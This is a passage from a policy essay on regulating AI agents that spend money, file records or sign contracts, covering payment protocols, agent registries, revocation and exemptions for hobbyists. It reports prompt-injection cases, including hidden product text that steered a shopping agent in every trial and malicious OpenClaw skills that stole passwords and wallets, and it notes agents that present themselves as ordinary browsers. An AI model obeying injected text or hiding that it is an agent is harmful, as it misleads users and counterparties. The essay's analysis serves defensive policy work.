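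The government might require payment agents to make no more than one payment in 10,000 against the user's instructions. One private regulator might test agents in simulated shops, while another might monitor live payments and lower an agent's spending limit as soon as complaints rose. A provider would pay whichever regulator suited its product and would have to follow that regulator's rules. The government would check whether each regulator's agents met the target, and could suspend or cancel the regulator's licence if they did not.

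A private regulator would differ from a certifier under a bill like S. 5051 mainly because it would write the requirements it enforces. A certifier normally checks an agent against a standard that someone else wrote. The government would judge the private regulator by its results.

The government could save many hours by doing one check per private regulator instead of checking every agent. Suppose ten private regulators together oversee 500 payment agents, and each check covers 30,000 payments and takes 1,000 hours. Checking every agent would take 500,000 hours. One check per regulator would take 10,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for six inspectors.

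However, a private regulator's average error rate can hide a dangerous agent. Suppose one regulator oversees 50 agents that all make the same number of payments. If 49 of them never make a mistake and the fiftieth gets one payment in 250 wrong, the average is one in 12,500, so the regulator meets its target. The government would also need a limit for the worst agent in each group and some way to identify that agent, such as complaints or refund rates.

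### Whether certifiers would compete on leniency

The most serious objection to a regulatory market is that an AI company may choose the most lenient private regulator. A strict regulator would lose customers, which would discourage the others from being strict. A company whose agent was refused by one regulator could also submit it to others until one approved it.

A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how strong this pressure can be. Industrial plants there had to have their pollution audited, and they chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to change this for a random half of 473 plants. The researchers assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors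 repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if they were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the readings they reported were just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution. Because the changes were all introduced at once, the experiment can't show exactly how much each one contributed. But it suggests that the false reports came from the way the plants hired and paid auditors, and that a regulator could reduce false reporting without having to find auditors who are more honest.

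Copying the whole remedy would remove much of what makes a regulatory market a market. If the government assigned each agent to a regulator at random and paid every regulator the same fee, no regulator could win customers with a faster or cheaper test. Hadfield and Clark would keep the choice and rely on the government to supervise the private regulators. For that to work, a lenient regulator must expect to lose more than it gains. If it gains *G* a year from being lenient, its licence is worth *V*, and the chance that the government catches it and cancels the licence within the year is *q*, leniency doesn't pay when

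*q* × *V* > *G*.

For example, if leniency brings in an extra $2 million a year and the licence is worth $20 million, the yearly chance of losing the licence has to be above 10% to deter leniency. That chance depends partly on the number of regulators. If there are only two, cancelling one licence could immediately leave half of the country's agents without a regulator, so the government might hesitate, and both companies would know it. The threat would be more credible if a rule let agents keep working for a few months, with low spending limits, while their providers found another regulator.

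Supervision of this kind works best for frequent, visible errors. If a private regulator approved agents that often bought the wrong thing, refunds would soon reveal it. But a rare shared fault, like the one in the checkout example, could stay hidden for years. Until it surfaced, a regulator that had never looked for such faults would have the same record as one that had, and lower costs. The government would therefore have to test some approved agents itself, using faults and attacks it had not disclosed to the private regulators. It would need its own engineers for that, so a regulatory market could reduce the need for public expertise but not remove it.

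## Checking permission when an agent pays, files or signs

Permission from a regulator or certifier matters little unless someone checks it when the agent acts. The counterparty is well placed to do this because it can refuse the transaction. Card networks and technology companies have published several designs for checking payments by agents. Public registers and signing services have far fewer designs to draw on.

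### One purchase, from instruction to receipt

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) can handle a purchase while the customer is away. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out what should happen after a customer, for example, asks an agent to buy a tennis racket and some balls from a particular shop for less than $300 and then goes to work.

The agent drafts two "open mandates", one limiting what it may buy and the other what it may pay. The customer approves them on a separate screen, which must not run on a language model. Either the customer or a trusted agent provider then signs them digitally. Each mandate includes the agent's public key, which anyone can use to check signatures the agent makes with the matching secret key. A thief who copied the mandates but not the secret key could not use them.

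The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a list of the items and prices. Software turns this list into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a price. The agent puts the hash into two "closed mandates" for this basket and signs them with its secret key. It sends the payment mandates to the customer's bank or wallet and the purchase mandates to the shop.

The wallet checks the signatures and compares the payment with the customer's limits. If everything matches, it issues a payment credential for this purchase. The shop checks that the basket is the one it signed and that the customer's limits allow it. Before taking the money, the shop's payment processor checks that the credential belongs to the same basket. Ordinary software has to make all these checks, even if the shop or wallet uses a language model to communicate.

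If the payment would total $320, the wallet must refuse it and send the agent a receipt with an error message. If the payment clears, the agent gets one signed receipt for the purchase and another for the payment. In a dispute, the parties can combine the mandates and receipts to establish what the customer approved and what each company saw.

AP2 also forbids the agent to try a second basket under the same mandate unless it has received a rejection for the first. Otherwise, an agent with a $300 limit could buy ten baskets at $290 each. But an agent under an attacker's control might ignore this rule. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of AP2, requires the companies checking the mandates to reject used ones and hold repeat purchases to a total limit.

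### What each network verifies

The card networks began with the more basic problem of telling a customer's agent from a malicious bot, which a shop's website often can't do. To help with this, Visa (2025) introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which an approved agent attaches a digital signature to its request to the shop. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the shop rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature with the agent's public key. The shop also checks it against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The signature includes a field called "agent intent", but this only indicates that the agent has come to look at a product or buy it, and doesn't record what the customer asked for.

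Mastercard registers and verifies agents before they can use its network. *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025) describes how each agent then receives "agentic tokens", secure codes that it can enter in a shop's ordinary card form. In March 2026 Mastercard and Google added Verifiable Intent, which *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes as a tamper-resistant record linking the customer's identity, instructions and purchase.

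Mastercard's draft specification *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) gives each part of the record a different lifetime. The customer's basic credential lasts about a year, permission for an agent to shop alone lasts between 24 hours and 30 days, and the agent's authorisation for a particular purchase lasts about five minutes. A stolen authorisation therefore expires within minutes, but a hijacked agent could keep creating new ones for up to 30 days if nobody cancelled its permission.

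China's card network, UnionPay, released its own framework in April 2026 after a test in which an AI assistant booked a taxi in Hong Kong. UnionPay (2026) lists four functions: managing agents' identities from registration to removal, recording and verifying what the user wants, sharing logins between companies, and authorising payments. Caixin's *When AI Spends, Card Networks Scramble to Keep Payments Safe* (2026) reports that UnionPay has also proposed a "Know Your Agent" registration platform, modelled on the certification of cash machines. China's payments association adopted the same phrase in its convention four months later.

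| Design | What it verifies about the agent | What it verifies about the purchase | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Its signature belongs to an agent that Visa has approved | The request came from that agent unaltered | The customer may not have wanted the product |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | Mastercard has registered it, and the customer has authorised its key | The amount, payee and shop fit the customer's limits | The product's brand, colour or size |
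| UnionPay's framework | Its registered identity | The user's recorded intent and consent to pay | The record may misstate a vague request |
| Google's AP2 | Its key matches the one in the customer's mandate | The basket and payment fit the customer's limits | The limits may be too loose, or a seller may have manipulated the agent's choice |

### Why a valid payment can still be unwanted

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent that used an earlier version of AP2 and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. They then hid text in one product's description telling the agent to rank that product first. The agent did so in all ten trials with the hidden text and in none of the ten without it. In six of the trials with the hidden text, the choice clearly contradicted the user's request. The mandates remained valid because nobody had forged a signature or altered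 a basket.

The test was small and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much older model than those on sale in late 2026. At the usual 5% significance level, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. The test measured which shoes the agent put first, not how many users bought them. In this version of the protocol, the customer still had to approve the basket and could have noticed the mistake, but a customer who has gone to work would not have that chance.

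Aviv and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the newer version. They identified 48 threats, eight of them high-risk in at least one configuration, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They built their own test system because no complete public one was available, so their results give little indication of how often such attacks would succeed against a real shop.

An honest mistake can get through in the same way. Mastercard's software can enforce the amount, payee and shop, but it treats a product's name, brand, colour and size as information only. If the agent buys a child's racket for $250 by mistake, the payment is still within the customer's limits. The customer could ask for stricter limits, such as a list of exact products, but then has to do more of the shopping.

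The bank may not have enough information to notice when an agent exceeds a shopper's instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), which reports on a discussion at a banking conference in November, points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. This is partly deliberate, since these designs protect privacy by showing each company only what it needs, so the payment network sees the total and the shop sees the basket.

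Verifying an agent's identity does not show that it is competent. Visa and Mastercard approve agents for their networks, but their published designs set no maximum error rate. *AIP* (2026), a draft agent identity standard that an individual submitted to the IETF, explicitly leaves preventing prompt injection to other systems.

A permit could supply the missing test result. The credential could include the permit number, the approved agent version and its per-payment limit, and the wallet would reject any payment that did not match. AP2 already lets developers define new kinds of limits, so this would probably not need a new protocol. The wallet would still depend on someone to report truthfully which version was running.

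### Filing in a public register

In Britain, a company can report changes online to Companies House, the official register of companies, using an authentication code that counts as an officer's signature. If a director gives an agent this code to report a new office address, the agent could also use it to report that the other director had resigned. Companies House can query or reject a suspicious filing, but the code has no limit such as "address changes only, until Friday".

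Britain has also required directors to verify their identity since November 2025. That makes it harder to register an invented person as a director, but it doesn't show that a real director asked for a particular change.

A filing could follow the same steps as the racket purchase. The director would sign an instruction naming the company, the type of filing and the new address. The agent would submit the filing with this instruction, and the registrar's software would reject the filing if the two differed. The director and the agent would both get a receipt, so that a director who had not asked for the change could object quickly. The method would work less well for annual accounts, because software can confirm that the agent filed the version the director approved, but not that the figures are correct.

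### Signing a contract

An electronic signature is better evidence that a document is unaltered than that the signer decided to sign it. Under EU law, a landlord who receives a lease with a "qualified" signature, the strictest kind, can check who the signer is and whether anyone has changed the text since it was signed. But the lease looks the same if the tenant gave an agent the signing PIN and the agent signed it. A company can instead use an "electronic seal", which is evidence that the document came from the company and hasn't been changed, but not that anyone read it.

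A tenant's mandate could allow the agent to sign a lease of up to 12 months at no more than €1,200 a month. If the landlord had seen these limits, then under the UN model law on automated contracting they probably could not enforce a five-year lease, because they would have known that the tenant did not expect one.

The drawback is that the landlord would also learn how much rent the tenant was willing to pay. In the racket purchase, the wallet can check the budget without revealing it to the shop. A lease doesn't go through a wallet, so a signing service would have to compare the lease with the tenant's limits and tell the landlord only whether it passed.

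Even then, the person who set the limits might have lacked the authority to do so. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current protocols can show that someone technically authorised an agent, but not whether that person had the legal power to do so or who is responsible for the result. For example, a trainee might have the password to authorise a purchasing agent but no right to commit the company to a five-year supply contract. Blycha and colleagues propose a register that links each agent to a legally responsible person, with the agent's legal limits written so that software can check them before each action.

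### Bovell's Visa for agents

In *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, the futurist Sinead Bovell proposes "BISA", an AI version of Visa. An agent that fills in forms or fixes code would need no licence, but one that spends money, signs contracts or moves financial assets might. To get a licensed agent, a customer would prove to BISA that they were a real legal person, much as they do when opening a bank account.

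An airline selling a ticket to the agent would have to check the agent's licence. If the agent booked the wrong flight, the customer would bear the loss. If the customer used the agent for fraud, the authority could revoke its licence. If someone hacked the agent, BISA would shut it down and handle the fraud protection. A business with 100,000 agents would tie those that make large transactions or negotiate with outsiders to a single corporate licence, so it would not need a licence for each one.

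The proposal makes clear who has to check and who is responsible, but Bovell sets no safety test for the agent. The licence mainly establishes who owns the agent. The division between mistakes and hacking would also cause disputes. If hidden text on a travel website causes an agent to book a more expensive flight, the customer could say that someone hacked the agent, and BISA could say that the agent made a mistake.

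### Hadfield's off-switch

Hadfield's registration proposal would require everyone who deals with an agent to check that it is registered. Hadfield compares a parallel scheme for registering AI models to hiring law, under which an employer can face penalties for failing to check that a worker has the right to work. If shops, banks and landlords had a similar duty, an authority could stop an agent from trading by revoking its registration, without having to find the computer it runs on or shut it down.

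Hadfield argues that this needs public law because a private scheme binds only its members and the parties to a transaction. Visa, for example, can stop an agent from using Visa cards, but it can't help a volunteer whose shift an agent has changed when no payment is involved. A public register, such as the one that the US bill S. 5051 would create, could cover all three kinds of high-power action.

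How quickly the off-switch works depends on how often counterparties consult the register. Suppose a new fault makes every purchase wrong in the earlier example of a product with 2.5 million purchases a week, averaging $200. If shops rely on a saved copy of the register, the agent can keep buying until they update it:

| Age of the shops' copy | Purchases after revocation, at most | Value |
|---|---|---|
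| 5 minutes | about 1,240 | about $250,000 |
| 1 hour | about 14,900 | about $3 million |
| 1 day | about 357,000 | about $71 million |

Checking the live register before every purchase would almost eliminate the delay, but a failure of the register could then stop every agent in the country. Singla tries to balance these two problems in *Agent Identity Protocol*, a newer version of the draft identity standard. It requires validation for every interaction, but the register checks vary with the type of credential and the rules on saved copies. A sensible rule might let a shop use an hour-old copy for a $20 purchase but require a live check for a $2,000 one. If the register went offline, the shop would refuse only the larger purchase.

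### Identifiers without names

The August 2026 workshop on agents designed a more private and less demanding system. An agent would register with a third party and receive a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". In such schemes, each counterparty normally sees a different identifier, so two shops can't easily combine their records of the same customer. The third party could still trace any identifier to a responsible person.

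An agent's registered profile could include who it acts for (its principal), what it may do, who authorised it and what it is trying to achieve. Hadfield and colleagues would let each counterparty decide how much to check. A shop selling a $5 notebook might ignore the agent's identity, while one selling a laptop might confirm that the agent's identifier exists. A bank moving a large sum might ask for proof of authority or the principal's name.

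The system must also handle agents that copy themselves, split or merge, including some that exist for only 20 milliseconds. If an agent divides a $1,000 budget among ten copies, each copy's profile should record its share and the agent it came from. Otherwise, each copy could use the original agent's authority to spend the full $1,000, for a total of $10,000.

Companies could adopt the workshop's design voluntarily, using existing standards, without a new law. But voluntary checks would make revocation less effective. If shops that handle 30% of an agent's sales never consult the registry, the agent could continue those sales after revocation and move more of its business to those shops. The two ideas would work well together if the law made checks compulsory above the trigger threshold and left them optional below it.

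### When an agent uses its owner's login

All three proposals assume that the counterparty knows it is dealing with an agent. In December 2025 ByteDance and ZTE released a phone in China with a built-in agent, Doubao, that could read the screen and tap it like a user. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) recounts that banks could not distinguish the agent's actions from the owner's. Amazon complained that Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop for its user, identifies itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*.

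American law currently gives shops little help. On 4 August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted an order that had stopped Perplexity's tool from buying things on Amazon. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court thought Amazon unlikely to win its claim under computer hacking laws. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the court considered the user, not Perplexity, to be the one accessing the site through the agent. The court left its decision in place in September.

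But the decision was about existing hacking laws, so it doesn't prevent lawmakers from requiring agents to identify themselves. Wu (2026) argues in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the law should presume an agent has its user's permission. The law could do that and still require the agent to identify itself.

The duty would work best if it fell first on the agent provider, which knows that its product is an agent. A shop should face a penalty only if it ignored an agent's disclosure or obvious signs of automation. A home-made agent could still log in as its owner, and neither rule would reliably catch it. The bank's ordinary limits would still apply, because they depend on the payment and not on who initiated it.

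### Unregistered agents and cryptocurrency

If banks turn away unregistered agents, some may use cryptocurrency instead. Hadfield and colleagues consider this especially dangerous because a cryptocurrency wallet needs no proof of identity and its payments are hard to reverse. They suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly tells them to use it. This would help with agents from large companies, but someone running an open-weight model could undo that training.

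Broughel, an economist who writes about regulation, discusses this problem in a response to an essay by Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson. The essay proposes requiring "untethered" agents, which nobody can trace to a responsible person, to hold capital. Since no one can compel the agent itself, the rule would apply to the companies it needs, such as payment firms and those that rent out computing power. Cowen and Pearson accept that an agent with its own hardware, stolen passwords or cryptocurrency could get around the rule.

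Broughel replies that criminals also evade the identity checks at banks, and that governments keep those checks because they improve behaviour overall. This is a good argument in the case of ordinary shopping agents. Most groceries and plane tickets come from companies that take cards, so an unregistered agent would lose most of its usefulness. The argument is weaker for an agent built for theft, which may need nothing from a legitimate shop.

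A small fee on each transaction might deter abuse that relies on making huge numbers of them. Broughel compares it to charging a penny for every email, which would end spam without anyone having to identify it. At one cent per payment, a household whose agent made two payments a day would pay $7.30 a year, while someone testing ten million stolen card numbers would pay $100,000. The fee would not deter a large theft made in one transaction.

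### People who have to prove they are human

A shop that must refuse unregistered agents has to identify them, and it will sometimes mistake people for agents. Suppose unregistered agents make 1% of a shop's million purchases, and the shop uses a detector that catches 90% of those purchases but also flags 1% of the purchases people make. It will flag 9,000 purchases by agents and 9,900 by people, so more than half of the shop's requests for proof that a buyer is human will go to people. Those who use screen readers or other software that makes their browsing look automated would probably be flagged most often.

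The shop could reduce the burden by asking for proof only when a purchase is large or unusual. If that applied to one purchase in 20, the shop would wrongly challenge about 500 people instead of 9,900, but unregistered agents could make small purchases without proof. Another option is to require no proof from people and give registered agents benefits such as higher spending limits. An agent pretending to be human would then have to pass the bank's normal checks for a human customer, including a fingerprint or a code sent to the owner's phone.

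### The power to shut agents out

Counterparties that can refuse unsafe agents can also refuse agents that compete with them. After the Doubao phone appeared, WeChat, the shopping site Taobao and the payment service Alipay blocked it. WeChat said the phone had triggered its security controls, while the phone's defenders suspected that the companies wanted to protect their traffic and data. Both motives could have played a part, and Sacks finds no agreement in China about which mattered more. In the Amazon case, the American court said a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

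Governments can misuse this power too. In Operation Choke Point, which the US Justice Department ran from 2013 to 2017, officials pressed banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. Broughel faults the officials for choosing those targets, not for acting through banks. On this view, governments can justifiably use intermediaries if a law openly targets conduct that nobody defends.

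Broughel's condition is a useful test, but registration only partly meets it. Few people would defend an agent that steals, but many would defend a hobbyist who hasn't registered a harmless one. A law could come closer to meeting the condition by requiring refusal only for revoked agents and for unregistered agents above the trigger threshold.

The economist Shruti Rajagopalan draws on the rules for ships, aircraft, drones, driverless cars and lorry companies to propose a way of governing AI agents. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* lists six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability and suspension. Rajagopalan tests existing liability law against three situations: one firm builds and deploys the agent, the developer and deployer are separate but known, or nobody can identify either. In the third, every liability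 doctrine fails because there is no one to hold responsible. The six layers are meant to ensure that there is always someone. An agent without a registration would be like a "stateless vessel", which every law-abiding provider may refuse to serve.

Shipowners have long avoided stricter rules at home by using registers such as those of Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which together account for more than two-fifths of the world's merchant shipping capacity. Agent providers could also choose registers with looser rules. Ports respond by inspecting foreign ships themselves and detaining dangerous ones. Similarly, a bank could set a low spending limit for agents from a register it did not trust.

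Rajagopalan's layers make it easier to find a responsible person, but a provider that Visa or a large bank has wrongly refused also needs a way to get that decision reversed. The law could require a network to publish its conditions, admit every agent that meets them and give reasons for each refusal. The network could suspend an agent immediately in an emergency, but would have to justify the suspension to an independent body within a few days. Small developers would need this protection most, because a company the size of Meta can negotiate with a card network, while a startup that loses access to payments may close before a court hears its case.

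## Where the line falls between hobbyists and businesses

A permit that a startup can barely afford would stop most people who build agents for themselves, so a permission system needs some exemption for small and private use. The distinction between "hobbyist" and "commercial" agents, the obvious basis for that exemption, mixes four questions: whether anyone earns money from the agent, whether it affects strangers, how many copies are running, and whose account is at risk.

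Whether people earn money from an agent often doesn't match how much harm it could do. A volunteer treasurer who builds an agent to pay a football club's bills earns nothing from it, but the agent spends the members' money. A retired teacher whose agent sells ten knitted hats a year earns money but can hardly hurt anyone. A programmer who gives an agent away may earn nothing even if 200,000 people use it. Bovell's split between personal and corporate licences would not settle these cases, because it depends on who owns the agent, not what the agent can do.

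### What people can run at home

OpenClaw, the best-known self-hosted agent, is free software that began as one developer's side project in late 2025 and went viral in early 2026. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) describes how it can read files, run commands, use online services and keep a memory between sessions. If the computer also holds a payment key or a browser logged in to a bank, OpenClaw may be able to spend money too.

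OpenClaw needs a language model, and the best open-weight models are now close to the leading closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months.

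Few hobbyists could run Kimi K3.1 Pro at home. Its 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*) would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, as much as about 47 top gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. But hobbyists can rent the model from its developer for $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $10 per million of output, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

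In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single graphics card costing under $2,500 could run small models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, although small models may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

The gap in reliability is wider. In repeated tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on one such card, completed most tasks at least once but was far less consistent than Claude Opus 5. A hobbyist's agent may therefore be able to do most of what a commercial one can, but fail much more often.

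### Security problems in OpenClaw

Many early users left their agents open to strangers. In January 2026 a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels on the public internet, according to MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that studies attacks on AI systems. The researcher could read the passwords and keys of connected applications and give the agents orders. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* (2026) reports that within a week the internet-scanning company Censys had counted more than 21,000 exposed installations. *ASTELD* (2026) cites figures showing that by spring about 500,000 were reachable from the internet, and that attackers could take over more than 15,000 of them through known flaws. These counts probably used different definitions, so they can't show how fast the problem grew.

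If an attacker took over 15,000 agents that could each spend $200, the total loss could reach $3 million, even though each owner might look like a hobbyist with little at stake.

OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, caused more trouble. A skill consists mostly of written instructions for the agent, and people share skills on a public registry called ClawHub. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. The skills stole saved passwords and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. Anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill without proving their identity. Requiring publishers to register under a verified name might have helped a lot, even without any test of quality.

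*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills among the 66,157 on ClawHub on 20 April, or just under 1%. By mid-July only 23 of them were still identifiable there.

Users had little help in spotting bad skills. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, examined 65,175 skills listed in June and found that 78% had no stars and no comments. About 85% of those they could read showed signs of privileged access, such as running commands or reading passwords, though the measure was so broad that a web address in the text could count. Three automatic scanners disagreed about 38% of the skills all three had checked. In a sample judged by two security reviewers, the scanners had flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills the reviewers thought deserved a closer look.

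OpenClaw itself also had many flaws. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories in eleven weeks. Akhond and colleagues studied 162 Reddit posts and 180 reports from OpenClaw's developer site and found 521 weaknesses, most often in controlling who or what could get access.

These are counts of weaknesses, and nobody has published a reliable total of the money lost. They may also make OpenClaw look worse than closed products, because anyone can read its code and report a fault. Its developers had closed 137 of the 180 reports. But version 2.0, released in August, still stored passwords and keys unencrypted and left its protective "sandbox" for untrusted code off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of a report in The Register.

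In *OpenClaw Enterprise*, an announcement on OpenClaw's blog, Lin (2026) concedes that IT departments in most organisations ban such agents by default. Households have no IT department, so the people most likely to run OpenClaw have the least protection.

### Home kitchens and small farms

Food law has long drawn this kind of line, usually by sales. Most American states let people sell some home-made food without a licence. Texas allows sales of up to $150,000 a year but excludes meat, fish and low-acid canned goods, according to the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns for looser rules. The cap used to be $50,000. Oklahoma raised its cap from $75,000 to $250,000 in May 2026, the Institute for Justice (2026) reports. In Texas, the label must tell buyers that the food comes from a private home that the government neither licenses nor inspects, according to Make Food Safe's *Recent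 Changes to Texas Cottage Food Law Consumers Should Be Aware Of*.

A bill that Colorado passed in 2026 replaces the state's sales limit of $10,000 for each cottage food product with a limit of $150,000 for all products combined, and requires yearly registration, according to Forrager's *2026 Cottage Food Bills* (2026). Under the old limit, a baker with 15 kinds of cake could sell $150,000 worth, while one who made only brownies had to stop at $10,000. A spending cap that applies to each card separately has the same weakness.

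Federal law exempts some larger producers from parts of its food safety rules. FDA's *FSMA Inflation Adjusted Cut Offs* gives the current limits, which apply to average yearly sales from 2023 to 2025:

| Producer | Limit | What changes below it |
|---|---|---|
| Farm, counting only fruit, vegetables and other produce | $34,324 | The produce safety rule does not apply |
| Farm or food facility that sells mostly to consumers or local shops and restaurants | $686,476 | Lighter requirements |
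| Any other food facility | $1,372,952 | Lighter requirements |

The middle row combines two measures, a farm's sales and who buys its food. A farm with $500,000 in sales qualifies for the exemption if it sells most of its food at its own stall, but not if it sells most of it to a distant supermarket chain. Nearby customers know where the food came from, and an outbreak among them is easier to trace. The farm must also show its name and address where it sells the food, and the FDA can withdraw the exemption if investigators link an outbreak to the farm.

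Rogers points out in *Exemptions Produce Safety Rule* that people who grow produce to eat themselves are exempt, however much they grow. An agent that touches only its owner's account is the equivalent case.

A sales cap limits how many people might eat the food, but not how dangerous each meal is. When the FDA proposed the produce rule, it estimated that farms with under $25,000 in produce sales had about 1.5% of the relevant acreage, so exempting them would affect few meals. Evidence about illness from sellers below the cap is poor. If a home baker makes four customers ill, health officials may never connect the cases, so a lack of reported outbreaks is weak evidence of safety.

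In 2015, 29 people in Lancaster, Ohio, got botulism from a church potluck, and one died. The cause was potato salad made from home-canned potatoes. A sales cap would not have covered the dish, because it was free, and the danger came from how the potatoes were canned. Texas bars home producers from selling low-acid canned goods in any amount. An exemption for small agents could likewise exclude a few dangerous actions, such as changing a medical record.

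### Drones and home-built aircraft

American drone rules depend on why someone is flying. A person who flies purely for fun takes a free online test and can correct any wrong answers, so nobody fails. Anyone else normally needs a remote pilot certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which requires a supervised exam costing about $175. Even an unpaid parent who films a school football match for the school's website needs the certificate, because the flight has a purpose beyond fun. By that reasoning, the club treasurer would need a licence to use an agent, but the student who tinkers with one would not.

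The FAA also uses weight. People who fly for fun must register drones of 250 grams or more, while other operators must register every drone they fly. An official task force arrived at 250 grams in 2015 by estimating how often a falling drone would kill someone. It assumed that a drone would fail once in every 100 hours over a crowded city, then estimated the chance that it would hit somebody outdoors and the chance that the blow would kill. For a 250-gram drone, it estimated less than one death per 20 million flight hours.

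The calculation left out collisions with aircraft. In January 2025 a hobbyist who had launched his drone to look at the Palisades fire in Los Angeles lost sight of the drone, and it hit a firefighting plane. The collision made a hole in the wing that cost at least $65,169 to repair and kept the plane out of service for several days.

The European Union dropped the distinction between leisure and commercial drones when its current rules took effect at the end of 2020. The rules depend mainly on the drone's weight, how close it flies to people and whether it stays in the pilot's sight, so a wedding photographer and a teenager flying the same drone in the same field follow the same rules. These kinds of thresholds can change as evidence accumulates. In January 2026, Britain lowered the weight at which flyers must pass a theory test from 250 grams to 100.

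For aircraft, the line depends on who built the machine and whether its passengers pay. Americans can build a plane at home if they do most of the work themselves, for education or recreation. The FAA inspects it and issues an "experimental" certificate. The owner then has to test it in a limited area, usually for 25 to 40 hours and without passengers, although a set of approved test tasks can replace the fixed hours. After that, friends may come along if the pilot tells them the aircraft is experimental. Nobody may pay to fly in it, with narrow exceptions for some flight training.

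Home-built aircraft are more dangerous than factory-built ones. A 2012 study by the US National Transportation Safety Board found that they made up about 10% of the country's private and other non-airline fleet but had 21% of its fatal accidents in 2011. American law accepts this because most of the people at risk have chosen to be on board. More than half of the home-built aircraft in that year's accidents had been sold by their builders. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many second-hand ones were flying, but new owners may not know an aircraft's quirks as well as its builder does.

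An agent could have a similar trial, in which its builder runs it for a month with a low limit and only on their own account before letting it handle a friend's money. But a passenger must be told about the risk and then choose to board the plane, whereas the buyer of Matt Robb's keyboard had no chance to refuse to deal with software. Consent can justify an exemption only for people who know they are dealing with an agent.

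### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The AI Act has one exclusion for private users and another for free software. A person who uses an AI system for a purely personal, non-professional activity does not have the duties of a deployer. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), an activity is professional if it brings a regular economic benefit or is part of someone's job, trade or freelance work. Someone acting on behalf of a business also has these duties, and criminal activity never counts as personal.

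If Robb had lived in the EU, his sale of one used keyboard would therefore probably have counted as personal, but buying and reselling keyboards every week would not. Even if the exclusion exempted Robb, Meta would keep its duties as the provider, because the Act covers the system even when every user is a private person.

The exclusion applies whether or not anyone else might be harmed. The European Commission's *Recital 13*, which explains this part of the Act, acknowledges that using an AI system can affect people other than the user, but does not treat this as a reason to end the exclusion.

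The other exclusion covers AI systems that developers release under free and open-source licences, which let anyone use, change and share them. It does not apply if the system is high-risk, does something the Act prohibits, or falls under the Act's transparency rules. The transparency rules matter most here. An open-source agent that only pays its owner's electricity bill could stay outside the Act, but one that negotiates with strangers would have to make clear that it is AI.

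According to the Act's recitals, software also loses the exclusion if its developer sells it, charges for related support, or uses people's personal data for purposes other than improving security or compatibility. Posting the code on a public site does not count as making money from it, and deals between very small companies do not end the exclusion.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendments that postponed the high-risk requirements, did not change either exclusion. It did extend relief based on company size, so that somewhat larger firms, and not only small and medium-sized ones, can now file simplified technical documents for high-risk systems. This is a sensible use of size, since it cuts smaller firms' paperwork without allowing them to sell more dangerous products.

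In China, a company using an agent internally generally avoids the filing requirements for AI services, according to the law firm Reed Smith, but regulators will probably require filings if the company offers the agent to customers or suppliers. Violations can lead to a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,700) or an order to shut down. An internal agent that moves millions could thus avoid a requirement that applies to a small product with a dozen outside customers. A Chinese standards committee has proposed separate guidance for "OpenClaw-like agents". Reed Smith recommends that companies keep a list of every agent, the person responsible for it and what it can access.

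### Four agents on either side of the line

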